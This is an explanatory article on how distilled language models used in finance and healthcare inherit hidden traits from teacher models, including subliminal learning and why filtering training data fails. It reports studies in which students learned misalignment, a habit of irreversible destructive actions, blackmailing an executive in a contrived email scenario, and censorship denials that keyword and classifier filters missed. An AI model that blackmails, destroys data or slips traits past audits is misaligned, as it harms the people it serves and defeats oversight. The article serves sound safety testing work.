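# Testing and monitoring for inherited behaviours in distilled language models deployed in finance and healthcare

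## Distilled models in banks and hospitals

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more expensive to run. The student gains much of the teacher's skill on some range of tasks and costs much less to run. Developers now routinely distil language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Banks, insurers and hospitals have adopted small distilled models because these are cheap and fast and can run on an institution's own machines.

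A student can also inherit its teacher's behaviours, such as a slant in financial advice or a refusal to discuss certain subjects. The institution that deploys the student often did not train it, and may not know which model the teacher was.

### Terms and forms of distillation

Distillation nearly always starts from an existing model, called the base model. The base model supplies the student's original weights (the billions of numbers that determine what a model outputs), and the student then learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. A trait is a stable tendency in behaviour, such as a brand preference or a political bias, and an inherited trait is one that the student has because its teacher had it. The most serious traits are forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer and users intend, such as deceiving a user. Ordinary mistakes, such as getting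 a sum wrong, are usually a sign of weak ability rather than misalignment.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model on example prompts and answers. An adapter, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of added parameters that a developer trains while the model itself stays frozen. Adapters let one model do several jobs. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes four software agents at Ryt Bank in Malaysia that share a single model, each loading its own adapter. One agent blocks unsafe requests, another works out what the customer wants, and the other two handle payments and general questions.

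Forms of distillation differ in what the student sees of its teacher. Suppose a bank wants a small model to sort customer messages, and a customer writes that she does not recognise a £40 payment. In the simplest form, the teacher answers "fraud report", and the developer fine-tunes the student on the message and that answer. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that this method needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can query the teacher can use it. A developer can also include the reasoning trace that the teacher writes before answering (the payment is unfamiliar, the customer mentions no lost card, fraud is more likely than a billing dispute). The student then learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer, including which considerations the teacher tends to raise or leave out.

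A richer signal comes from the teacher's output probabilities. Say the teacher puts 80% on "fraud report", 15% on "complaint" and 5% on "routine query". Writing q(a) for the teacher's probability of answer a and p(a) for the student's, training minimises

−Σ q(a) log p(a),

a quantity that is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A student that puts 98% on fraud and 1% on each alternative has the right answer, yet it scores 0.94 (using natural logarithms), against 0.61 for a student that matches the teacher exactly. Training keeps pushing until the student also shares the teacher's second and third preferences. *Distilling Knowledge in Gastroenterology*, a study that used pathology reports from the Mayo Clinic, gives this as the attraction of the method: the student captures the teacher's confidence and its finer decision boundaries along with the correct labels. It would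 capture a prejudice in those boundaries just as well.

In a language model, the same comparison happens at every token. The text can come from the teacher or, in on-policy distillation, from the student, with the teacher supplying its probabilities for each next token given what the student has written so far. Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher copy is given a verified solution along with the question, the student copy is given only the question, and training narrows the gap between their predictions. The bank might give the teacher copy its fraud manual instead. The student would then have no outside model to inherit from, but the effects of the manual, including its errors, would end up in the student's weights.

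### Why institutions use them, and where

The most obvious reason banks and hospitals use distilled models is cost. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed Chinese hospitals running DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. They estimate that the full model costs a hospital at least 2 million yuan a year, while the distilled version with 32 billion parameters costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan. Speed also matters when a customer is waiting. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) report that their 12-billion-parameter banking assistant responds three to five times faster than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at a twentieth to a fiftieth of the cost.

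Another reason is confidentiality, since a model on the hospital's own servers sends no patient records to an outside company. Lv and colleagues found that local deployment was the main choice of the hospitals they surveyed, partly because of government policy and partly because patient records are hard to de-identify. The systematic review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* also lists auditability and local governance as reasons for local deployment. Suppliers are responding to the demand. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026) covers three developers whose new models run on laptops or single chips.

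The best-documented deployments in health care are in China. Lv and colleagues reviewed announcements by ten early-adopting hospitals below the highest rank, made in the first weeks after R1's release in January 2025. Eight of the ten ran a distilled version. Chongqing University Three Gorges Hospital used the 70-billion-parameter model for disease analysis, report interpretation and treatment recommendations, while Gongyi People's Hospital used the 32-billion-parameter model for uses including medical records and clinical care. Peking University Third Hospital states that it connected both the full and the distilled R1 to its medical systems. Some of these hospitals will have changed models since.

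Global Times' *China’s central bank vows to promote applications of AI large language models* reports that the Postal Savings Bank of China deployed a "lightweight" DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. Yicai Global's *China's Financial Sector Hastens Integration of DeepSeek LLMs* reports that the Bank of Jiangsu uses one to check contracts and reconcile valuations. The smaller R1 models that DeepSeek released at the time were all distilled, though neither report describes the banks' models that way. Yicai Global also quotes the China Banking Association's chief information officer as saying that banks rarely use such models for core services like transfers.

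FinRAG-12B is further along, with more than 40 financial institutions using it to answer questions from a bank's own documents. It counts as distilled in the broad sense because at least three-fifths of its 98,648 training examples come from synthetic question-and-answer sets, which another model wrote. A small model is not necessarily distilled, though. *John Snow Labs Launches First Commercial Medical Decision Models* (Pennic, 2026) describes private models that process clinical text in under 50 milliseconds, for less than $16 per million notes. A hospital buying such a product has to ask how the vendor trained it.

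### The supply chain

The developer builds the teacher, the distiller trains the student on the teacher's outputs, the vendor builds a product around the student, and the deployer puts that product into use. One company may fill several of these roles, and the base model often comes from another company.

In one home-care case, each party sees only part of a distilled model's origins and behaviour. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that decides, for each caregiver, whether an agency should contact them about an open shift. Wang collected 11,621 decisions that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, the teacher, had made in production for 17 organisations, and used them to train a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The resulting student costs about a seventh as much per decision and has 2.5 times lower median latency, but had not begun to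 serve live traffic at the time of writing. OpenAI and Alibaba each know how they trained their own model but cannot see the student. The distiller has the student, the base model's weights and every distillation example, and can put new questions to the teacher, but cannot inspect the teacher's internals or the data used to train the teacher or the base model. A home-care agency would see the decisions and the stated reasons for them.

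A hospital running a distilled R1 is better placed, at least in principle, because it could obtain the student, the base model and the teacher. DeepSeek built the students from other companies' open models, as names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B show, and R1 itself is open. It is doubtful whether hospitals make use of this access. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of China's top 100 hospitals. In 32 cases the hospital did not disclose the version, and in the other 26 it reported R1, which can mean either the full model or a distilled student. Only 21 disclosures mentioned any assessment before deployment, and none explained how the hospital had carried it out. These figures come from public announcements, so the hospitals may know more than they published.

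Distilling a model can be inexpensive. Katerenchuk and colleagues put the training cost of FinRAG-12B at $1,800. They trained it partly on a public dataset of synthetic answers. Whichever model generated those answers is a teacher to every student trained on them, though no contract links its developer to any bank. US bank supervisors have begun to ask about vendors and the vendors' subcontractors, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), but a teacher's developer may be neither, which limits what these questions can uncover. Medical devices raise a similar problem. MedTech Dive reports that device makers who build on a third party's model may not know how it works, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has proposed confidential files that model developers could submit voluntarily. Such files would inform the regulator but not the hospital.

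Ryt Bank avoided the problem by building its own model, which few institutions can afford to do. Chua and colleagues write that the reasons included the opaque training data of open models, unclear legal responsibility, and update schedules set by vendors.

### Four levels of access

What a tester can find out depends on which of these models and records are within reach.

| Access | What it allows | Who typically has it |
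|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending prompts and reading answers, including pairs of prompts that differ in one feature | A bank using an assistant that its vendor hosts |
| The student's weights | Also reading exact output probabilities and the model's internal state, with no limit on the number of tests | A hospital running the model on its own servers |
| The student's weights and the base model | Also running the same prompts through both, to see what distillation changed | A deployer whose vendor names an open base model |
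| The student's weights, the base model, and the teacher or its training data | Also checking whether the teacher had the trait, or searching the data for its source | The distiller, and deployers of fully open models |

Real cases do not always fit the rows. A bank might be able to query a public teacher without ever holding the student's weights. Access to a teacher may also be limited to queries, as in the home-care case. A teacher's answers can be inconsistent, in which case a single answer is weak evidence of a trait. When Wang reran GPT-5.4-nano on 150 of its own recorded prompts, it gave the same decision only 72.7% of the time.

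An institution has the most access when the teacher and student models are both open. *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* used the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to write training examples for Llama models of 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. A hospital that repeated this process would have access to everything except Meta's original training data.

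A deployer can reject a model without knowing where its behaviour came from. If a credit assistant treats two identical applicants differently, the bank can show this by querying it, and should not use the assistant. The origin matters for repairing the model and for judging what else it may have inherited from the same source.

### Three outcomes to look for

A student model can inherit a bad trait from its teacher, and the home-care agent came close to passing one on. An early version approved only 2 of 49 candidates because minor tags in caregivers' profiles were acting as vetoes. A one-line change to the prompt raised the number to 40, and Wang distilled the agent only after its behaviour had settled. If the training data had come from the early version, the student would probably have learned the vetoes too, and editing the prompt might no longer have removed them. That fault would at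 least have been visible in the recorded decisions, whereas in subliminal learning a trait passes through data unrelated to it in meaning. Researchers have seen subliminal learning mainly when teacher and student share a base model.

Distillation can also weaken a good trait in the student. FinRAG-12B started from Google's Gemma 3, which scored 80.2 out of 100 for citation quality on a set of banking questions. After training, the score fell to 73.1. The same training raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 4.3% to 12.0%. Its developers intended this increase because the untuned model too often answered when the documents did not contain the answer. GPT-4.1 scored 70.8 on citations, so a bank that compared FinRAG-12B only with GPT-4.1 would have seen a better score and missed the decline from Gemma 3.

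Finally, the student may show a trait that neither its teacher nor its base model had. Song and Zheng cite earlier findings that a student can closely imitate a teacher's answer style without having the competence behind it. Such a student might explain a drug interaction incorrectly but in the teacher's confident style. The teacher had both the style and the knowledge of pharmacology, and the base model may have had neither. New behaviour can also arise when the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, because it then has to continue from text that the teacher's examples never covered.

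Sorting a finding into one of these categories can be hard. Wang's student approved 23.2% of the caregivers that the teacher had rejected in its recorded decisions, about the same as the teacher's own 21.8% on a re-run. A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made each decision. Measured against the scheduler's judgements, the student was slightly more accurate overall than the teacher, 88.8% against 86.6%, but it approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, against the teacher's 19.9%. With one scheduler and so few cases, part of that gap may be chance. If it is real, the student may have exaggerated the teacher's leniency or kept some from Qwen3-8B, for which Wang gives no comparable figure. The training data could also be responsible, because Wang had removed recorded rejections that did not cite a hard conflict, which would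 make any student more likely to approve caregivers.

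## How a student picks up traits from a teacher with the same base model

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a trait can pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers alone. Most later work uses a version of its procedure.

### The number experiments

The researchers turned one copy of a base model into a teacher, either by fine-tuning it or by giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation. In the best-known case, the prompt told the teacher to love owls. The teacher then continued short lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They fine-tuned a second copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining lists without the owl prompt, then asked it about its favourite animal. The student named owls far more often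 than it had before fine-tuning, even though the teacher's lists contained only numbers.

The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Both groups trained on number lists, so neither the data format nor fine-tuning itself can explain the gap.

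Misalignment also passed through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. In a version closer to ordinary distillation, a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer and looked aligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number lists from a malicious teacher and classed 29.55% of the student's valid answers as misaligned. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also passed through eight further tasks, including summarising news stories.

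Transfer seems to depend mostly on the teacher and student sharing a base model, rather than on hints about the trait that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues looked for such hints by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and giving models the examples in a prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Changing the student gave better evidence. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preference for owls to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a hint about owls that any model could read, the Qwen2.5 student should have picked up the preference too. Transfer between different GPT models also mostly failed. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably began as the same partly trained model. Later experiments have found some transfer between unrelated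 base models, but it was usually much weaker.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. The distilled R1 models in Chinese hospitals don't meet this condition, because they combine DeepSeek's teacher with another company's base model. Self-distillation does meet it. So does the process of a vendor that fine-tunes an open model for banking, has it write synthetic examples, and then trains the next version from the same open model on those examples.

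### Why the starting weights matter

Gradient descent trains a model in many small steps, each of which adjusts all the weights in the direction that most reduces the current error. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student and teacher started from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small such step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

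The reason is fairly simple. Write w for the shared starting weights and w + d for the teacher's, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On a given input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to

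JᵀJd.

The student's step points towards the teacher if its dot product with d is positive. That product is dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|², the squared length of the difference in outputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for these inputs. If the teacher got its trait from a gradient step towards naming owls, d is the direction that most increases owl-naming, so the student's step increases it too.

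The argument holds whatever the inputs are about, which is why training on number lists can pass on a trait just as training on conversations about owls can. But it requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. If the models are unrelated, the difference in their outputs reflects everything that separates them, and training the student to reduce that difference need not move it along d. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits although its training included no images of digits and none of the outputs that stand for them.

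The theorem covers much less than the experiments do because it concerns a single training step, whereas real training takes hundreds or thousands, each starting from different weights. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the digit network through many steps and found that the pull towards the trait stayed weakly positive throughout and helped to cause the transfer. This is some support for the theory, but it comes from a toy network.

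A student can also move towards the teacher without acquiring much of the trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student learns fastest in the directions that most affect the training outputs. Suppose a model had only two weights, training had raised both of the teacher's weights by 1, and the owl preference depended on the second. Suppose also that the first weight affects the number lists much more, so that each step of the student's training closes 10% of the remaining distance for the first weight and 0.1% for the second. After 100 steps, the first weight has practically reached the teacher's value, while the second has covered about 10% of the distance. After 1,000 steps, the second has covered 63%. After a short training run, the student could therefore reproduce the number lists well but have little of the preference.

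The theorem also does not apply to teachers that get their trait from a system prompt, as the teachers in the owl experiment did. Such a teacher has exactly the same weights as the untrained student, so the weight difference d is zero.

### What the student learns from the data

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers teachers whose trait comes from a prompt. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which make up its internal state. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in some direction when added to the activations. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activations, and the average shift that fine-tuning on numbers generated by the teacher causes in the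 student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the teacher had no prompt, the student's alignment was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions.

On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model's weights. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changed numbers. The student then learns an internal shift that reproduces those numbers, and the same shift gives it the liking for cats. A different base model would need a different shift to produce the same numbers, which would explain why the trait seldom passes between different base models.

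Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it was writing its numbers, with the prompt still in place, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they added the shift to a model with no prompt, its numbers passed on the trait. Undoing the learned shift in the trained student removed over half of the trait's expression. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that could not make the model prefer them, and no student acquired those preferences.

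A single vector probably does not explain everything. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves part of the effect unexplained even for a preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* disputes the central claim for prompted teachers. In its experiments, students imitated a steering vector when the researchers steered the teacher but not when they prompted it. Skills are a harder test than preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they could construct reached 48.8%. It failed entirely on counts larger than those in the teacher's training, while the student got some of them right.

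Schrodi and colleagues studied which parts of the data carry the trait. At most positions in a number list, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same next token. At a few, they would write different ones, such as 384 and 391, which Schrodi and colleagues call divergence tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), they found that transfer mostly disappears when training ignores these tokens. An earlier proposal was that particular numbers are tied to particular animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes, for example, "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues weakened this proposal by showing that transfer survives training on data without such numbers. The divergence-token and steering-vector accounts are compatible, since a shift in the teacher's activations would change its output exactly where the choice of token was close.

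The signal that carries a trait may differ between models. Shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that order and context matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) built artificial lists that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

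Individual examples are weak evidence of whether a student will pick up a trait. Liu and colleagues scored each number list by how much more probable it became under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts. The score barely predicted how one training step on that list would change the student (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When they trained ten students on groups of lists sorted by score, each group's average score predicted the accumulated change after 200 steps much better (0.77 to 0.85). An auditor who checks examples one at a time therefore gets a weaker signal than one who averages scores across many examples.

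### Dependence on LoRA and on the prompt

Some researchers doubt that the effect matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how many independent directions the adapter can change each block of weights in. Transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA training.

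That conclusion has not held up. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, transfer was strong at every rank they tested and with full training. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full training in a small Pythia model.

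LoRA is therefore unnecessary for the effect but makes it easier to produce. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained student cannot memorise thousands of lists, so it learns a simpler change that accounts for them all, such as a preference for cats. In support, they found that a high-rank adapter that had barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists acquired it about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter, or more strongly, once they added a penalty for large weights. This should worry institutions, because low-rank adapters are popular for the same reasons as small models.

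Nief and colleagues' other finding, which is harder to dismiss, comes from training students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves under one system prompt and testing them under another. The prompts were Qwen's default, that default with ChatGPT's name and maker substituted, and an empty prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers at rank 32 that mentioned wolves.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
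|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The student's preference can be overwhelming when the training and test prompts match, but the training prompt makes almost no difference when they don't. Nief and colleagues traced this to the adapter's effect at tokens present in both training and testing, especially the name "Qwen". Applying the adapter only at that name recovered most of the preference. With an empty prompt, the formatting tokens that surround every message played the same role.

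Feng and colleagues trained and tested their students under the same default prompt, so their experiments don't contradict this result. A bank that tests a student under its own system prompt could therefore miss the trait and encounter it later, when a software update restores the default prompt. It would be prudent to test under both prompts, and also under the one used in training if the vendor will disclose it.

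### Agents trained on cleaned records

An institution is more likely to worry about an agent that can act on accounts or files than about a harmless trait such as a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher based on Llama-3.1-8B to delete things habitually by fine-tuning it on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as listing files and generating reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "purge" and "wipe", and trained a student with the same base model on the rest.

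In tests on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the terms of service, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs that varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. An institution that trained and tested only one student could have got the 8.8% model, then retrained on newly generated data and deployed a model that chose destructive actions much more often.

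Some of the increase came from the teacher's style rather than its habit of deletion. The teacher's plans were short and began with a command, and a student that copies this style acts at once instead of investigating. To help separate the two effects, the researchers used a control student whose teacher had learned from the same 150 tasks with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. This student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. The researchers then let the agents investigate before acting and ran their commands in a simulated system. In this setting, 33.9% of the original student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the untrained model. The difference between the two students is the best estimate of how much the habit of deletion contributed.

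The trait may have been detectable in the cleaned data. A second language model audited 1,200 plans and flagged only one for removal, and removing it did not reduce transfer. But the filter had discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the mix of remaining tasks might itself have carried a signal. Transfer persisted, however, in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

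The student's general ability hardly changed. It scored 65.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.4% for the untrained model, and scored slightly higher than that model on school maths. It almost always complied when a task explicitly forbade destruction. The habit appeared when instructions left room for judgement, as they would for an agent told to "sort out" a dormant account or a duplicate patient record.

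### How much transfers

The amount of training data strongly affects how clearly a student picks up its teacher's trait. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 animal preferences and compared each student with a control student. The teacher's animal stood out from all the alternatives in 2 of the 16 cases when students trained on 1,000 number lists, and in 14 when they trained on 40,000. Students trained on small datasets often picked up an approximate version of the trait. For example, a student whose teacher loved tigers leaned towards lions.

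The same pattern appeared with a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil. Language-model judges rated 2.0% of the control student's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7% for the evil teacher's students trained on 10,000 lists, 23.0% for those trained on 20,000 and 33.7% for those trained on 40,000. Human judges gave similar ratings. A vendor that tests a student trained on a small pilot dataset may therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale. Financial datasets can reach this size, as FinRAG-12B's did, though not all of its examples came from one teacher.

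Repeating a small dataset is a poor substitute for new examples. Dong and colleagues found that, with the total fixed at 60,000 training rows, transfer increased with the number of distinct lists. Chen and colleagues give the plausible explanation that each token the teacher writes is a random draw from its probabilities, and learning the fainter directions amplifies the noise from those draws. Averaging out this noise takes new examples, because repeated ones contain the same draws. When they gave the student the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred examples were enough to recover a steering vector almost exactly, while tens of thousands of examples without those probabilities recovered it much less accurately. Distillation from probabilities may therefore need far less data to pass on a hidden trait.

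Diluting the data with clean examples does not reliably stop the student from picking up a trait either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a fixed set of trait-carrying examples had little effect on the student by itself, but the trait grew stronger as the researchers added clean data.

A stronger trait in the teacher generally produces a stronger trait in the student, but not in proportion. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered teachers towards unsafe behaviour at several strengths, distilled students from harmless data, and tested them on 100 harmful requests. In Llama-2, little transferred until the steering passed a threshold, when the transfer ratio jumped to between 0.25 and 0.32. In Qwen2.5, the ratio rose continuously, to as much as 0.61. A safe result at one steering strength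 in one model is therefore weak evidence of safety at another strength or in another model.

The kind of trait also matters. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examined a teacher's bias towards a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed to students in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Traits that depend on a condition can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. If a rule tied to a customer's or patient's name can pass through number lists, harmful rules might too. Dang and colleagues, however, found no transfer of a deletion habit that depended on a trigger phrase, possibly because their teacher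 had learned it only weakly.

Even a careful test of the teacher may not predict what its students will inherit. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on synthetic documents to give them a preference for bears, and varied how the documents expressed it. First-person statements produced a stronger preference in the teacher than third-person ones, but a weaker preference in the student. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about the same but substantially weakened the student's.

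## Transfer between model families and the limits of filtering

A student can inherit traits from a teacher in another model family by training on its ordinary answers to ordinary questions. The weakness of subliminal learning between unrelated base models therefore does not by itself protect a hospital running a distilled R1. Experiments in 2026 found that deleting the answers that show the trait often does very little to prevent this, while replacing the same answers with another teacher's can work much better.

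### Swapping the teacher

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the source of three unwanted traits in Gemini models. The team started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models score about the same on safety tests after pretraining and SFT alone as they do after the rest of their training.

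One trait was negative emotion, which the team measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong and having a second model rate its distress from 0 to 10. Another was date confusion, or doubting that the year is 2026, which the team tested with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year. The last was blackmail in a contrived scenario where the model handles a company's email and can use an executive's affair as leverage. Date confusion is the most likely of these to cause problems for a bank, because bank documents are full of recent dates.

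The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these behaviours, and built four datasets from them. One kept the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote new answers to every prompt for one of the other three. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset. Because all four datasets used the same prompts, any large difference between the student models had to come from the answers.

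Blackmail and date confusion appeared in the student trained on Gemini's answers but not in the one trained on the original answers. The Kimi and GLM students also matched their teachers in direction, but not in strength. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so a deployer could not have predicted how strongly the student would show either trait by testing the teacher. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, and then hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

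Next, the team guessed which prompts might be responsible and identified two groups: 540 where an answer involved role-play and 734 where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for the role-play prompts and the original answers for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and doing the reverse removed it. The same swaps with the date prompts had the same effects on date confusion. But when the team deleted either group and kept Gemini's answers to the remaining prompts, the corresponding trait barely changed.

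The likely reason is that deletion leaves the student with no example of how to behave in those situations, so it generalises from the remaining 90% or more of the data, all from Gemini. A replacement answer gives it a different example to generalise from. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it is prone to role-play and treats the scenario as a story to act out. A developer who searched the data for threats and extortion would have missed the examples that mattered.

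Even a small part of a data mixture can matter. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that had drawn a refusal, under 1% of the total, increased blackmail even when all the other answers were original. A vendor that adds a small public dataset to its own banking examples should therefore find out which model wrote that dataset.

### A replication with open models

Arthur Conmy repeated the work across model families, using publicly downloadable models and 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo source. Generating the answers and training the student cost about $33 for one trait, excluding filtering.

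Conmy's teacher model for blackmail was Google's Gemma 4, which blackmailed in almost every run of the scenario. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in about 5% of runs before training on Gemma's answers and in 26% afterwards, with three training runs giving between 21% and 31%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%. Keeping those prompts but having Qwen3.5-9B answer them cut it to 8.7%. Qwen blackmailed in 2% of runs, so replacing the answers may not have removed all of the trait.

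His censorship experiment is a clearer warning about content filters. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, based on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, denied 1% before training and about 35% after, even though a classifier had removed every answer it flagged as sensitive for China. The classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 items. Some of the effect may have come from answers on politics in general, and an experiment in finance found no transfer of censorship.

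Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the data. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen supplied the answers and fell to about 5% when Gemma 3 answered the same prompts honestly.

Stricter filtering only slightly reduced the transfer of negative emotion. Conmy trained a Qwen student on answers from Gemma 3 after deleting all 1,011 that a judge had rated at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still expressed more distress than a control student whose teacher was Llama 3.1. Combining several passes of the judge nearly doubled the deletions, to 1,988, but lowered the student's average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63. Both scores indicate mild distress, well below the teacher's level.

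Several of Conmy's attempts failed. A student based on Qwen3.5-9B and trained on Gemma 4's answers almost never resorted to blackmail (0–1%), even though it engaged with the scenario, and the reason is unclear. A Llama 3.2 3B student reached at most 3%, but nearly half of its responses in that test broke down into gibberish, so the result is weak evidence about inheritance. Conmy could not study date confusion because none of his candidate teachers showed it, and his test also failed to detect it in several Gemini models.

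He also had to abandon Qwen's base model for the censorship experiment because it was already censored. A deployer could easily face the same problem, and inspecting the distillation data would not reveal it.

### Why deletion fails

In the DeepMind experiments, changing the answers affected blackmail and date confusion in Gemini 3 Flash, so neither pretraining alone nor the prompts alone can explain these traits. Pretraining may well contribute to negative emotion, however, since Gemini showed more of it than Olmo after both had trained on Olmo's data.

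Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and Conmy's teachers and students came from different companies. But it is hard to rule out entirely. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as Olmo's do.

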